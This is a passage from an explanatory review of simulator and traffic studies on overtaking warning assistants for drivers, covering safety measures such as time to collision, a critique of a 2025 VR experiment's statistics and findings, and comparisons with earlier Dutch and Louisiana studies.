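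Both readings can be right, since a driver can lose comfort and gain safety at the same time. There is also some evidence that patient people overtake more carefully. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes earlier work in which drivers whose answers to a 44-item questionnaire marked them as patient and careful needed larger gaps before they would overtake. But the questionnaire measured patience as a personality trait, not how long drivers waited to overtake. When *Road safety of passing maneuvers* added drivers' questionnaire scores to a model of head-on collisions, none of the best versions included the patience score.

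Drivers may also wait longer for reasons other than caution, such as heavy oncoming traffic or time spent reading the display. Bauske and Fleig suggest that part of the delay they found may reflect the extra information drivers had to process.

Hesitation can make a pass more dangerous. Sevenster, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in drivers' gap acceptance decisions during overtaking*, timed 25 people in a simulator from the moment they could see an oncoming car until they either pulled out or swung back into lane. The oncoming car gets closer while the driver decides. If it is 12 seconds away and the pass takes 8, a driver who pulls out at once finishes with about 4 seconds to spare. A driver who takes 3 seconds to decide finishes with about 1 second to spare, but would count as more patient if patience were measured by following time.

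Long waits and small safety margins can occur together. *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads* (Llorca and Farah, 2016) compared drivers on Spanish roads with people in an Israeli driving simulator. Across all the gaps recorded, people in the simulator had been following for an average of 82 seconds, and drivers on the road for 62. Yet when passing a car, the simulator group finished with an average of 3.4 seconds to spare, compared with 9.4 on the road. The longer wait probably didn't cause the smaller margin, because the simulator group was younger, drove in different traffic and couldn't get hurt.

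### What the measures of waiting leave out

Measured following time depends on which waits the researchers count. Llorca and Farah analysed only waits that ended in a pass, so their data exclude the most patient drivers, such as those who stay behind a truck until it turns off.

Percent time spent following is the share of travel time that drivers spend stuck behind slower vehicles. Researchers usually estimate it by counting a car as following when its headway is below a cut-off, but they disagree on the cut-off. Hegeman, Tapani and Hoogendoorn used 5 seconds. The Highway Capacity Manual, which American engineers use to grade roads, used 3 seconds, and NCHRP's *Improved Analysis of Two-Lane Highway Capacity and Operational Performance* (2018), a US research report, recommended 2.5. A driver 70 metres behind a truck at 80 km/h has a headway of 3.2 seconds, and is following by the first definition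 but not by the other two.

NCHRP also recommended dropping percent time spent following, because it was difficult or impossible to measure on real roads. The replacement is follower density, the number of vehicles per kilometre multiplied by the share that are following. With 10 vehicles per kilometre and 60% of them following, the density is 6 followers per kilometre. Both measures describe how well traffic is flowing, so they improve whenever a driver gets past a truck, even on a blind bend.

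Overtaking frequency, the number of passes per trip or per kilometre, measures how often a driver takes the risk of overtaking but not how large that risk is each time. It also depends on how many slow vehicles are on the road, so it is fairer to compare drivers by the share of slower vehicles they pass.

### What the driver turned down

The gaps that drivers accept or reject are closer to what a warning is supposed to change, the decision to pull out. In Sevenster and colleagues' terms, a driver rejects a gap by waiting until the oncoming car has gone by. The critical gap is the shortest gap a driver would accept. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the gaps that drivers accepted and rejected.

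Accepted gaps alone can mislead, because most gaps on a quiet road are long and even an impatient driver will mostly accept long ones. Rejected gaps show whether the driver passed up any shorter ones.

The measured length of a gap also depends on where researchers time it. If two oncoming cars pass a roadside post 20 seconds apart, they will pass a driver coming towards them at the same speed only 10 seconds apart. Drivers would therefore seem much more cautious in a study that timed gaps at the roadside than in one that timed them from the driver's seat.

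A long gap doesn't guarantee that a pass ends with time to spare, because the driver may pull out late or accelerate slowly. Among passes that ended close to an oncoming car, Farah and Azevedo estimated that each extra second of accepted gap added only about 0.02 seconds to the time left at the end. The link would be stronger if they had included passes that ended comfortably, but researchers still shouldn't use the gap as a substitute for the time left at the end.

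### How close the pass came

Time to collision measures closeness directly. For two cars approaching each other, it is:

time to collision = distance between their fronts ÷ sum of their speeds

Time to collision shrinks throughout the pass, so it is lowest as the overtaking car gets back into its lane. For a completed pass, the minimum time to collision therefore equals the safety margin in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*. Llorca and Farah used a slightly different margin, the time until the overtaking and oncoming vehicles actually met. If both cars are doing 90 km/h with a time to collision of 3 seconds, and the overtaking driver immediately slows to 70 km/h, they meet after 3.4 seconds.

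That difference matters for an assistant because it can calculate time to collision while there is still time to warn the driver, but can measure when the cars actually met only afterwards. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review that concentrates on junctions, sorts surrogate measures by whether they can be calculated before the event or only after it.

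Two further measures, which Farah and Azevedo credit to Minderhoud and Bovy, take account of how long the danger lasted. Researchers choose a critical time to collision and look only at the moments when the actual value was below it:

time below critical = sum of the time steps in which time to collision < critical value

integral below critical = sum of (critical value − time to collision) × time step, over the same steps

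Suppose the critical value is 3 seconds and the driver finishes with 1 second to spare. At steady speeds, time to collision falls by one second every second, so the driver spends 2 seconds below the critical value. The shortfall grows from 0 to 2 seconds over that time, so its integral is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 seconds squared. For a single pass at steady speeds, then, the time below the critical value and the integral add no information to the minimum time to collision. They are more useful over a whole trip, because they can be summed across passes. The integral also gives extra weight to the closest passes, so one with 1 second to spare counts as much as four with 2 seconds to spare.

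None of these measures covers the vehicle that the driver has just passed. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* used 1,287 simulator passes. In 463, the driver returned to the lane with less than 1.5 seconds to the oncoming car, and in 492 the driver cut in less than 2 seconds ahead of the passed car. Only 256 passes were in both groups, though chance alone would have produced only about 177.

They also need an oncoming car. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has no time to collision at all, and the pass vanishes from the data. The ratio of available to required sight distance, which Bauske and Fleig calculate at the point of no return, fills that hole:

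ratio = length of road the driver can see ÷ length the driver needs to see

A ratio below 1 means the driver committed to overtaking without enough road in view, whether or not a car was coming. However, speeding can raise the ratio. In the formula's worked example, a driver passing at 105 km/h needed 340 metres and one passing at 128 km/h needed 245. With 300 metres in view, the ratio is 0.88 for the first driver and 1.22 for the second, provided the researchers use each driver's real speed. Studies that use the ratio should therefore also report overtaking speed.

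### Counting the risk of a whole trip

Each of these measures bears on one part of a simple calculation:

overtaking risk per trip = number of overtakings × chance that each turns critical × harm if it does

A critical pass here is one that leaves less than a small margin, such as 1.5 seconds. The harm includes the chance that such a pass becomes a crash and how severe the crash would be. Salah and colleagues similarly divide risk into exposure, closeness to collision, severity and persistence, and conclude that no single surrogate measure is valid everywhere.

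Waiting helps only if it lowers one of the three factors. The following numbers are invented, with the harm of a critical pass at the driver's usual speed set to 1:

| Driver | Wait before each pass | Passes per trip | Chance each is critical | Risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20 s | 4 | 1% | 0.040 |
| Waits longer, takes equally short gaps | 40 s | 4 | 1% | 0.040 |
| Waits longer and turns down short gaps | 40 s | 3 | 0.4% | 0.012 |
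| Waits longer, then takes shorter gaps | 40 s | 4 | 2% | 0.080 |

A driver could end up in the second row by letting gaps pass regardless of their length, perhaps from checking the road less often. The wait doubles, but the gaps this driver accepts are no better than before. In the third row, the risk falls by 70%, mostly because the driver is choosier about gaps. This driver also makes one fewer pass, because one of the trucks turns off before a long enough gap appears. Waiting by itself lowers the risk only by avoiding passes in this way.

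Following time is the same in the last three rows, but the risk varies almost sevenfold. The third driver could also lose some of the safety gain by passing faster to make up for lost time. If the extra speed made each critical pass 50% more harmful, the risk would be 0.018.

### What the wait itself costs

The table leaves out the danger of sitting behind the truck. On the Spanish roads, drivers overtaking a car started an average of 9.8 metres behind it, and the cars they passed were travelling at about 67 km/h, which gives a headway of roughly half a second. If the car ahead had braked hard (at 7 metres per second squared) and the driver behind had taken 1.5 seconds to react, the second car would have hit the first at a relative speed of about 38 km/h. Most people would survive that, and a head-on collision at country-road speeds is far worse, but a driver may spend minutes following this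 closely for every few seconds in the oncoming lane.

If a minute of close following carries a risk of 0.01 on the table's scale, waiting an extra twenty seconds behind each of four trucks adds about 0.013. The driver who turned down the short gaps is still safer than before the warning, but keeps about half of the 0.028 reduction in risk. The driver who waited longer for equally short gaps is now at greater risk than before the warning.

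This probably overstates the added risk, because many drivers close up only just before they pull out and hang further back for the rest of the wait. Closing up also shortens the pass, though in Farah and Azevedo's model its effect on the time left at the end is small enough to be due to chance. A useful study would record headway throughout the wait, not only at the start of the pass, because a driver who waits 40 seconds at a two-second headway is in much less danger than one who waits 20 seconds at half a second.

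### Do close passes predict crashes?

The accounting depends on critical passes being related to crashes. Farah and Azevedo tested this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of very rare events, such as floods, from observations of less extreme ones.

They used the same 1,287 simulated passes, driven by 100 people, which included nine head-on collisions. They set the collisions aside and fitted a curve to the minimum times to collision in the 463 passes that ended with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They then extended the curve to zero, where the cars would touch. The formula is:

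chance of a crash = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ × (0 − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the centre of the curve, σ is its spread and ξ sets how quickly its tail thins out. The method works with maxima, so Farah and Azevedo made the times negative, and their estimate of μ was −0.993, or about one second from collision. With σ = 0.383 and ξ = −0.236, the square bracket is 0.388, which gives a 1.8% chance that a critical pass ends in a crash. This estimate used no collision data and was very close to the actual rate of 1.9%, or 9 out of 472.

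The model did much worse on new data. Another 100 people drove in the same simulator, with vehicle speeds that varied more than in the first experiment, and again had nine head-on collisions, this time in 562 passes. The model predicted three, and three other versions of it predicted 1.4, 3.4 and 16.3. Farah and Azevedo attribute the error to the different speeds. That is plausible but not reassuring, because an overtaking assistant might well change speeds too.

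The estimates also depend on the researchers' choices. In an alternative version of the method, raising the cut-off for a close pass from 0.25 to 1.5 seconds reduced the estimated chance of a crash per pass from 0.6% to 0.05%. The observed crash rate was 0.7%.

A larger problem is that the crashes were simulated. If about one pass in 140 ended in a collision on real roads, few people would overtake. Real drivers leave more room, and both they and the oncoming driver can act to avoid a collision. Even a margin of zero doesn't always mean a crash. The smallest margin that Llorca and Farah recorded on Spanish roads was −0.4 seconds, past a truck. That would mean the oncoming vehicle had drawn level before the overtaking driver was fully back in lane, yet the pass counts as completed. Perhaps somebody used the hard shoulder, or the measurement was slightly off.

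Researchers have applied the method to other manoeuvres on real roads. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* used 4,189 lane changes filmed on 29 stretches of motorway to estimate lane-change crashes. But success with one kind of crash doesn't guarantee success with another. Farah and Azevedo cite a study that found a severe mismatch between near misses and actual rear-end crashes, the kind a driver risks during a long wait behind a truck.

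A shorter minimum time to collision is decent evidence of a more dangerous pass, and researchers can reasonably use it to compare drivers with and without a warning in the same traffic. They can't yet use it to estimate how many head-on crashes a warning would prevent.

### Which measures would show that a driver waited for safety?

Averages are a poor guide to safety because the danger lies in the worst passes, which are rare. If 1 pass in 100 is critical, an experiment with 200 passes in each condition will record about two critical passes in each, too few to show whether a warning had halved the rate. Researchers need either many more passes or a looser threshold for critical, such as 3 seconds.

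They also need to offer drivers the same gaps and the same slow vehicles with and without the warning. Under those conditions, the following pattern would be convincing evidence that drivers waited for safety:

- They reject short gaps more often and accept long ones about as often as before.
- Fewer of their passes end with a small margin, and fewer begin with a sight-distance ratio below 1. The ratio matters most for passes that met no oncoming car.
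- They don't pass a larger share of the slower vehicles, and they don't pass them faster.
- They keep at least as much headway while they wait.

Following time would normally rise too, because a driver who refuses short gaps has to wait for a longer one. If it rises and nothing on the list changes, the drivers have only lost time.

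## What did the 2025 experiment with overtaking warnings find?

When Bauske and Fleig tested their prototype in a virtual reality driving simulator, drivers stayed behind slower vehicles for longer with warnings than without. But they overtook about as often, reached similar speeds and had no better view of the road when they committed to a pass.

### The drivers and the roads

Bauske and Fleig recruited 25 people, of whom 20 finished. They excluded one finisher who had no driving licence and analysed data from the other 19. The 20 finishers were 19 to 60 years old, averaging 27, and 15 were men. All had played 3D video games. The 19 licensed drivers had driven an average of about 9,100 km in the previous year, with individual totals from 0 to 35,000 km.

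Each person wore a headset and sat in a cockpit with a steering wheel, pedals and a seat that could move with the car. They drove a pickup with an automatic gearbox along country roads with bends, hills and woods. The vehicles they caught up with had target speeds of 70 to 85 km/h, and oncoming traffic travelled at up to 100 km/h.

Everyone drove 28.8 km, which took about 21 minutes, in each of three conditions:

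- with no assistant
- with a warning icon that lit up when the driver should not overtake
- with the same icon plus the distance in metres to the next stretch where the view would be long enough

The order of the drives varied between participants. Before each drive with a display, Bauske and Fleig explained how it worked and offered up to five minutes of practice. They told participants that a blank display was not a suggestion to overtake, that they never had to overtake, and that they should drive as they would in real life.

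They stepped in only when a driver got stuck behind a convoy. The prototype is designed for drivers who overtake one vehicle at a time, so a long queue could have blocked the road for the rest of the drive. After a driver had followed a convoy for 30 seconds, every vehicle in it except the one directly ahead pulled over and parked.

### Longer waits and similar passes

| | No assistant | Icon | Icon and distance |
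|---|---|---|---|
| Time behind a vehicle before overtaking it | | Longer (p = 0.03) | Longer (p = 0.01) |
| Overtakings per driver | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Median ratio of available to required sight distance | About 2 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Median time from the warning ending to crossing the centre line | 6 to 8 s | 6 to 8 s | About 5 s |

Following time increased moderately, by 0.59 standard deviations with the icon and 0.75 with the icon and distance. The two displays did not differ significantly. Most waits lasted between 10 and 40 seconds.

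Bauske and Fleig predicted that the assistant would raise the median sight distance ratio at the point of no return, but it did not. In every condition, some drivers committed to a pass with a ratio below 1, meaning they could see less road than they needed.

The passes also looked similar. In all three conditions, drivers typically spent 5 to 6 seconds in the opposite lane and returned 2 to 3 seconds ahead of the vehicle they had passed. They may have left slightly more room to oncoming traffic with the icon alone. Bauske and Fleig compared these figures by eye, without a statistical test, so they could have missed small differences.

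The icon doesn't seem to have hurried drivers, despite the worry that they would treat a blank display as permission and pull out as soon as the icon disappeared. With the icon alone, they typically took 6 to 8 seconds to pull out after it disappeared (last row of the table). In the drives without an assistant, the computer recorded when a warning would have ended, and drivers took about as long after that moment.

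With the distance display, the delay was shorter and varied less, probably because drivers could prepare. One driver said that thanks to the numbers you would "not be surprised by an overtaking opportunity". Preparing is sensible, but it could also lead drivers to spend less time looking at the stretch of road that has just come into view.

These delays come only from passes without oncoming traffic, so the comparison leaves out the more dangerous case of a driver who sees an oncoming car and hurries to overtake before it arrives.

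### One crash while overtaking

There were 14 collisions. Nine happened because the simulated vehicles handled junctions badly or appeared in awkward places at the start of a drive, and four because drivers misjudged turns or strayed from their lane. In the remaining collision, a driver ignored the lit icon, tried to pass two cars at once and hit an oncoming vehicle they had overlooked.

A single crash can't show whether the warnings reduce crashes, but it does illustrate that an assistant that only gives advice can't help a driver who has decided to overtake. The driver who crashed said afterwards that they preferred the distance display because it made them feel more patient and relaxed.

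### Was the trip any safer?

According to the paper's abstract, the displays "enable more patient driving and thus increase overall driving safety". One way to check whether the safety gain follows from more patient driving is to multiply the number of overtakings by the chance that each turns critical and the harm if it does, as in the previous section.

Drivers overtook 7% more often with the icon than without an assistant, and 2% less often with the icon and distance. Bauske and Fleig saw no great difference between the numbers, and such small changes could easily be due to chance. There is no sign in the sight distance ratio that each pass became less likely to turn critical, or in the similar speeds that a crash would have done less harm. On these figures, overtaking risk per trip hardly changed.

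The extra waiting may have added a little risk. On the scale used for the invented drivers in the previous section, a critical pass at the usual speed counts as 1. If 1% of passes turn critical, the drive without an assistant has a risk of 0.097 and the drive with the distance display 0.095. If each wait was 5 seconds longer, the drive with the distance display included about 48 more seconds behind other vehicles. At the earlier guess of 0.01 per minute of close following, that adds 0.008, four times the reduction from overtaking slightly less. The added risk would be smaller if drivers stayed farther back while they waited.

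The averages therefore resemble the invented driver who waits 40 seconds instead of 20 and then accepts gaps just as short. Bauske and Fleig concede that the assistant, "in its current form", does not make overtaking safer as measured by the ratio. They argue that it changed when people overtook, but not how they did it. However, the icon mainly assesses whether the driver will have enough road in view, so if drivers had chosen better moments, the ratio should have improved.

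Bauske and Fleig's other evidence comes from interviews. Eleven of the 19 participants said that the assistant made them drive more patiently, and seven said that it made the decision to overtake easier. These answers are some evidence, but Bauske and Fleig had asked directly whether the assistant made participants more patient or put them under pressure to overtake. The participants did not think that the assistant made the overtaking itself safer.

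### Why the view did not improve

Bauske and Fleig blame errors in the prototype's predictions, which did not allow for drivers' average peak speed of 128 km/h. For the middle half of passes, the predicted time to the point of no return was roughly 20 to 80% too long. A driver who pulled out with a blank display could therefore still commit to passing where the view ahead was too short.

Drivers also sped in another simulator study, Griffith University's *Overtaking Heavy Vehicles Preliminary Results*. They averaged about 133 km/h while overtaking trucks, and even the slowest broke the 100 km/h limit. People may take more risks in simulators, but Bauske and Fleig's participants said they also floor the accelerator on real roads to finish overtaking quickly.

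Prediction errors are a plausible explanation, but there are at least two others. First, the warnings had little to improve, because even without an assistant, drivers could typically see about twice as far as they needed to. Most of them were apparently already waiting for a decent stretch of road.

Second, the median is little affected by the worst passes, which are the ones a warning should prevent. In all three conditions, the middle half of the ratios ran from about 1.2 to 2.6. If 10% of passes without the assistant had a ratio below 1, and the icon prevented every one of them, the median would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.1. Comparing the share of passes below 1 would have been a better test.

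The median ratio of 2 also makes the drivers look more careful than they were, because it seems to be partly a result of speeding. They could typically see about 400 metres when they overtook, so a ratio of 2 suggests a typical required distance of around 200 metres, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide. In the earlier worked example, speeding cut the required distance by more than a quarter. This doesn't bias the comparison between conditions, since speeds were similar in all three.

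### Why drivers may have waited longer

Bauske and Fleig hoped the waits were longer because drivers saw the icon, accepted the advice and waited for a better view. Some surely did, but several other things could have lengthened the waits.

Bauske and Fleig mention the time drivers need to take in extra information. This fits the distance display, whose numbers changed every second and distracted some people. It fits the icon less well, because drivers rated driving with the icon as needing slightly less attention than driving without any assistant.

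The convoy rule might be part of the reason why waiting longer did not reduce the number of overtakings. The icon also lit up when there was too little room between the next two vehicles, which discouraged drivers from passing a queue one vehicle at a time. Once they had waited for 30 seconds, the queue dissolved and left them a single vehicle to pass, whereas a convoy on a real road would usually still be there. The rule could therefore have lengthened the waits of drivers who heeded the icon and then made overtaking easier for them. It applied in all three conditions, but it would have mattered most to drivers who stayed in the queue.

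People also knew they were trying out a safety device, because Bauske and Fleig had explained it to them minutes earlier, so some may have waited out of politeness.

The measure counts only waits that ended in overtaking, so it could miss some patient driving. Because this could happen in any of the conditions, it is unlikely to have caused the difference between them.

### Was it the right statistical test?

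Bauske and Fleig compared following times with the Mann-Whitney U test, which assumes that the two sets of measurements come from different people, but the same 19 people drove in every condition. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they used for several questionnaire results, compares each person with themselves and would have been the natural choice.

If the test treated every pass as a separate data point, ten passes by one patient driver would count as ten independent pieces of evidence, and the p-values would be much too small. The published figures suggest that it didn't. The published p-value is 0.03, but with about 190 passes per condition, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations would give a p-value far below 0.001. With one average per driver, an ordinary t-test gives about 0.08, or 0.04 if it only looks for an increase.

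So they probably compared 19 averages with 19 averages. Ignoring the pairing probably made the evidence look weaker than it was, because differences between patient and impatient people usually make changes within each person harder to detect.

The result for the icon alone is fragile for another reason. Bauske and Fleig compared two displays with the baseline, so they had two chances to find a difference by luck. If the published p-values don't already allow for this, the simplest correction doubles them to 0.06 for the icon alone and 0.02 for the icon with distance. It is fairly likely that drivers waited longer with the distance display, and somewhat less certain that they did with the icon alone.

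Bauske and Fleig write that varying the order of the drives eliminated carry-over from one drive to the next, but it only spreads such effects across the conditions. One participant who drove without the assistant after using the distance display said they now realised how much they would like to have it. Someone who has just spent 21 minutes with warnings may not drive the way they did before. If habits from the assisted drives lingered, the true effect on following time could be larger than the measured one.

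### How many passes would it take?

The flat sight distance ratio is also weak evidence that the warnings did no good, because the experiment was far too small to detect a change in rare, dangerous passes. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

passes needed per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of passes that turn critical without the warning, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

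If 1% of passes are critical and the warning halves that to 0.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 passes per condition. Bauske and Fleig had roughly 190 per condition. At ten passes per drive, they would have needed about 470 drivers instead of 19.

If 1% of passes were critical, there would be a one in seven chance that none of the 190 passes made without the warning was critical.

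A looser definition of a critical pass makes the task easier:

| Share of passes that are critical | Share if the warning halves it | Passes needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

The experiment was therefore big enough to detect a halving only if about a fifth of all passes were critical. Bauske and Fleig describe ratios below 1 as rare, which suggests a lower share than that. (The formula treats every pass as independent. Passes by the same driver tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed, while comparing drivers with themselves lowers it.)

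The warnings may have halved the number of the most dangerous passes, or doubled it, without anyone being able to tell.

### Playing against the system

Three of the 19 drivers described reactions close to the opposite of patience. One said the distance display made them consider whether they could overtake despite the warning, and compared this to the "game" of beating the arrival time on a navigation device. Another made a similar comment. A third found that the icon alone gave no reason for its advice, and felt tempted to "compete against the system and overtake despite the warning".

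These reactions count as behavioural adaptation, because the designers did not intend them and they could lower safety if drivers acted on the temptation. They aren't risk compensation, because none of the three drivers said that the assistant made them feel safer. They felt challenged or doubted that the warning was right. An obvious remedy for the third driver is to show the reason for the warning. Bauske and Fleig suggest optional icons for bends, hills and junctions, though these would do less for someone who enjoys beating the clock.

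All three were talking about the display they liked less, so letting drivers choose their display might also help. Drivers in general reported little temptation. When Bauske and Fleig asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much the assistant tempted them to overtake, the median was 2 for each display, though one person gave the icon a 5.

One driver's remark sounds much more harmless but is closer to risk compensation. The driver said that "you have to look less with the assistant", because without it you are always searching for a chance to overtake. Looking less is reasonable while the icon is lit, since the driver shouldn't be overtaking then anyway. It becomes dangerous if the habit continues after the icon goes out, when only the driver can spot an oncoming car. The experiment did not track where people looked, and Bauske and Fleig recommend eye tracking for future studies.

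The drivers liked the assistant. Twelve of the 19 ranked driving without it as the worst of the three conditions, and only one ranked driving without it as the best. Most said they would almost never switch it off. The simple icon scored higher for usability than the distance display, at 85.0 against 78.6 out of 100. A warning can only work if people leave it on, but people can like a system because it makes the drive more relaxing, even if it doesn't make them safer.

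### What others could do with the data

Bauske and Fleig have published the recordings as an open dataset called TOWARDS, along with the code for their predictions. It contains 1,240 minutes of driving and 576 overtakings. (The averages for the 19 drivers add up to about 562, so the unlicensed driver presumably made the other 14 or so.) The files record up to four vehicles ahead, the next oncoming vehicle, the driver's use of the pedals, and whether the warning was on and why.

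With these records, researchers could work out the gaps drivers turned down, how closely they followed while waiting and how near each pass came to the oncoming car. They could also count the passes drivers began while the icon was lit, and compare that with the drives without an assistant, where the computer recorded when the icon would have been lit. The count would help to test Bauske and Fleig's explanation. If drivers nearly always waited for the icon to go out and some still committed to a pass with too short a view, the predictions were the problem and better ones should help. If drivers often pulled out while the icon was lit, better predictions alone won't change much.

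As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis, or a follow-up experiment with the corrected predictions.

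## Do other studies of help with overtaking agree?

Few researchers have tested an overtaking assistant on drivers. The study most like the 2025 experiment is almost twenty years older and had a similar result. People with the assistant overtook about as often as people without it. Other researchers have tested warnings sent by radio, warnings about cyclists, and speed limiters. None of them found that drivers left more room to oncoming traffic, though some did not measure it.

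### A green sign and a red one

Hegeman's group tested its assistant on 24 people, who drove a simulated two-lane road for 15 minutes with it and 15 minutes without. The assistant calculated how much time the driver had to overtake, given the vehicle in front and the oncoming traffic, and showed a green sign if there was enough and a red sign if there was not.

The number of overtakings did not change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, because a green sign means drivers can go, and the green bars in the Groningen junction experiment were associated with faster driving and closer crossings. But with only 24 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate increase. Men overtook more than women, but people who scored high on sensation-seeking, a trait linked to risky driving, did not overtake significantly more than others. People reported feeling more activated after the drive with the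 assistant, so it doesn't seem to have lulled them.

The drivers rated the assistant low for both usefulness and satisfaction. Some complained that it showed red when they could have passed safely, and others that it showed green when they could not. Both groups may have been right, because drivers take different amounts of time to overtake. Suppose the assistant shows green for any gap of at least 11 seconds. A driver who needs 6 seconds to overtake has 5 to spare and would have accepted a shorter gap, while a driver who needs 10 has only 1 second left. Overtaking times that far apart were common among the drivers Hegeman filmed.

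In the 2008 dissertation *Assisted overtaking*, Hegeman concluded that the assistant had little effect on safety, comfort or efficiency in the simulator, as long as its threshold left more than three seconds to the oncoming vehicle. Hegeman also concluded that most drivers already overtake safely. If so, the benefit of a warning has to come from the minority who take risks, and a sample of 24 would include only a few of them.

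An earlier study, *Test of a virtual advanced driver assistance system to support overtaking manoeuvres* (Hegeman, Brookhuis and Harms, 2006), compared the assistant with a change to the road. People drove an ordinary rural road in a simulator without help, with the assistant, and with occasional 2 km stretches set aside for overtaking, which the researchers announced to them. Participants appreciated both kinds of help, though the 24 drivers in the other test did not like the assistant much. An announced stretch gives drivers a reason to wait, much like the distance display in the 2025 experiment, and it needs no sensors in the car.

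### If every driver obeyed

In the 2009 traffic simulation by Hegeman, Tapani and Hoogendoorn, a computer moved each vehicle along a two-lane road, and every simulated driver obeyed the overtaking assistant.

They tried thresholds from 8 to 14 seconds. In the busier direction, drivers overtook about a third less often with the longest threshold than with the shortest. With thresholds of 8 and 9.5 seconds, times to collision fell below 3 seconds. With 11 seconds, drivers overtook about as often as in traffic without an assistant. Subtracting the average overtaking time of 7.8 seconds from the thresholds roughly matches the times to collision, leaving 0.2 seconds at the shortest threshold, 1.7 at 9.5 seconds and 3.2 at 11.

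An assistant with a lax threshold can therefore shorten the wait. At 8 seconds it approves gaps that many drivers would have refused, so they spend less time behind the truck but pass closer to oncoming cars. A strict threshold has the opposite effect, and the wait can grow faster than the number of overtakings falls. If a driver meets 800 oncoming cars an hour at random intervals, gaps of at least 14 seconds are only about a quarter as common as gaps of at least 8. Overtakings fell much less in the simulation, presumably because a driver who misses one gap usually stays behind the truck and takes a later one.

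*Assisted overtaking* reports that when the assistant's minimum gap was 11 seconds, drivers overtook slightly more and spent less time following, yet times to collision never dropped below 3 seconds. Hegeman designed the assistant to encourage hesitant drivers as well as to restrain bold ones. A bold driver who used to accept 8 seconds now has to wait for 11, but a hesitant driver who used to insist on 14 now goes at 11, so overtakings rise if there are enough hesitant drivers. Those drivers have become less patient and take slightly more risk, but this isn't behavioural adaptation because the designer intended it.

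The result depends on whether drivers obey the signs. If bold drivers ignored the red sign and hesitant drivers trusted the green one, the hesitant drivers would take more risk and the bold drivers would not take less.

### "Do not pass" in Louisiana

Drivers in a Louisiana simulator often disobeyed a warning not to overtake. *Development of a Simulation Test Bed for Connected Vehicles* (Ishak, Osman and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that relied on radio messages from oncoming cars. It displayed "DO NOT PASS" when an oncoming car with a radio was less than 8 seconds from colliding with the driver's car.

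Twelve people each drove two of four versions of a straight rural road, in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of cars had radios. In every version they caught up with five cars travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), with oncoming traffic at 50 mph (80 km/h). Ishak and colleagues had also built an alarm that would sound if a driver pulled out anyway, but they couldn't use it because of a temporary limitation of the simulator.

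| Cars with radios | Overtakings, out of 30 chances | Begun with the warning showing | Average time to collision at the end | Average headway when pulling out | Average time in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 0 | 2.9 s | 0.37 s | 2.9 s |
| 25% | 24 | 4 | 2.6 s | 0.39 s | 3.1 s |
| 50% | 21 | 7 | 3.0 s | 0.48 s | 3.2 s |
| 75% | 28 | 17 | 2.4 s | 0.60 s | 3.5 s |

Time to collision did not differ significantly between the versions when drivers pulled out or when they returned. The share of overtakings that began under a lit warning rose to 61% as the number of radios increased. Ishak and colleagues saw no sign that the warning deterred anyone. A driver who had waited until the oncoming car was 8 seconds away would have finished with 4 or 5 seconds to spare instead of 2 or 3.

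Drivers had little reason to obey the warning, because doing so meant refusing nearly every gap and waiting until the road emptied. The oncoming cars were 4 to 16 seconds apart. If those are times at a fixed point on the road, as the usual definition of headway implies, even the longest gap lasted only about 9 seconds for a driver moving towards it at 35 mph. Only gaps of 14 and 16 seconds would have been long enough to keep the warning off at the start. Ishak and colleagues recommended adding gaps of 18 and 20 seconds to future tests.

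The number of chances to overtake that drivers let go by is a crude measure of patience. Drivers apparently waited for all the traffic to pass 8 times without warnings, and 6, 9 and 2 times with the three versions of the warnings. These counts don't suggest that warnings made drivers more patient, but only six drivers tried each version, so one or two impatient people could account for the 2.

Headway did change significantly, with drivers staying further behind the slow car before pulling out when more of the oncoming cars had radios. The increase from 0.37 to 0.60 seconds is about 3.6 metres at 35 mph. The longer headway was safer, but starting from further back probably explains why drivers also spent more time in the oncoming lane, which was somewhat less safe.

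These results are less favourable than the report's abstract, in which Ishak and colleagues write that about half of all cars need radios for the warnings to improve safety significantly. In their conclusions, they call a system with less than full coverage "not an effective means" of avoiding dangerous overtaking. The improvement in the abstract is the longer headway, and even that is doubtful at 50%. Headway when pulling out differed from the version without radios at p = 0.06, which is significant only because they set the limit at 10%. Average headway over the preceding five seconds did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). They also seem to have treated each overtaking as independent in their tests, although sets of five came from the same driver.

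The Louisiana Transportation Research Center's two-page summary (2018) reports that time to collision did not change, but it does not mention the overtakings that began while the warning was showing or the longer time drivers spent in the oncoming lane.

### Leaning on the alert

The same Louisiana project included a small piece of direct evidence for risk compensation. Ishak and colleagues had 30 people drive with and without a warning of a collision with the car in front, and used a questionnaire to class 10 of them as aggressive and 20 as non-aggressive. The aggressive drivers kept a significantly longer time to collision with the warning. The non-aggressive drivers' time to collision did not change significantly on average, but video showed a few of them following more closely when the warning was on. When asked, they said they knew the system would alert them if they got too close.

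In a third experiment, 81 people changed lanes with help from a blind-spot warning. Their shortest time to collision with the car behind got longer until half of the cars had radios, then got slightly shorter at 75%. Ishak and colleagues suggest that drivers felt more comfortable and accepted smaller gaps. Three-quarters of drivers at the highest level said the warnings made lane changes more comfortable, compared with 43% at the middle level. But the drop at 75% was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the drivers who admitted to relying on the collision warning are better evidence.

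### Can a safety system make overtaking worse?

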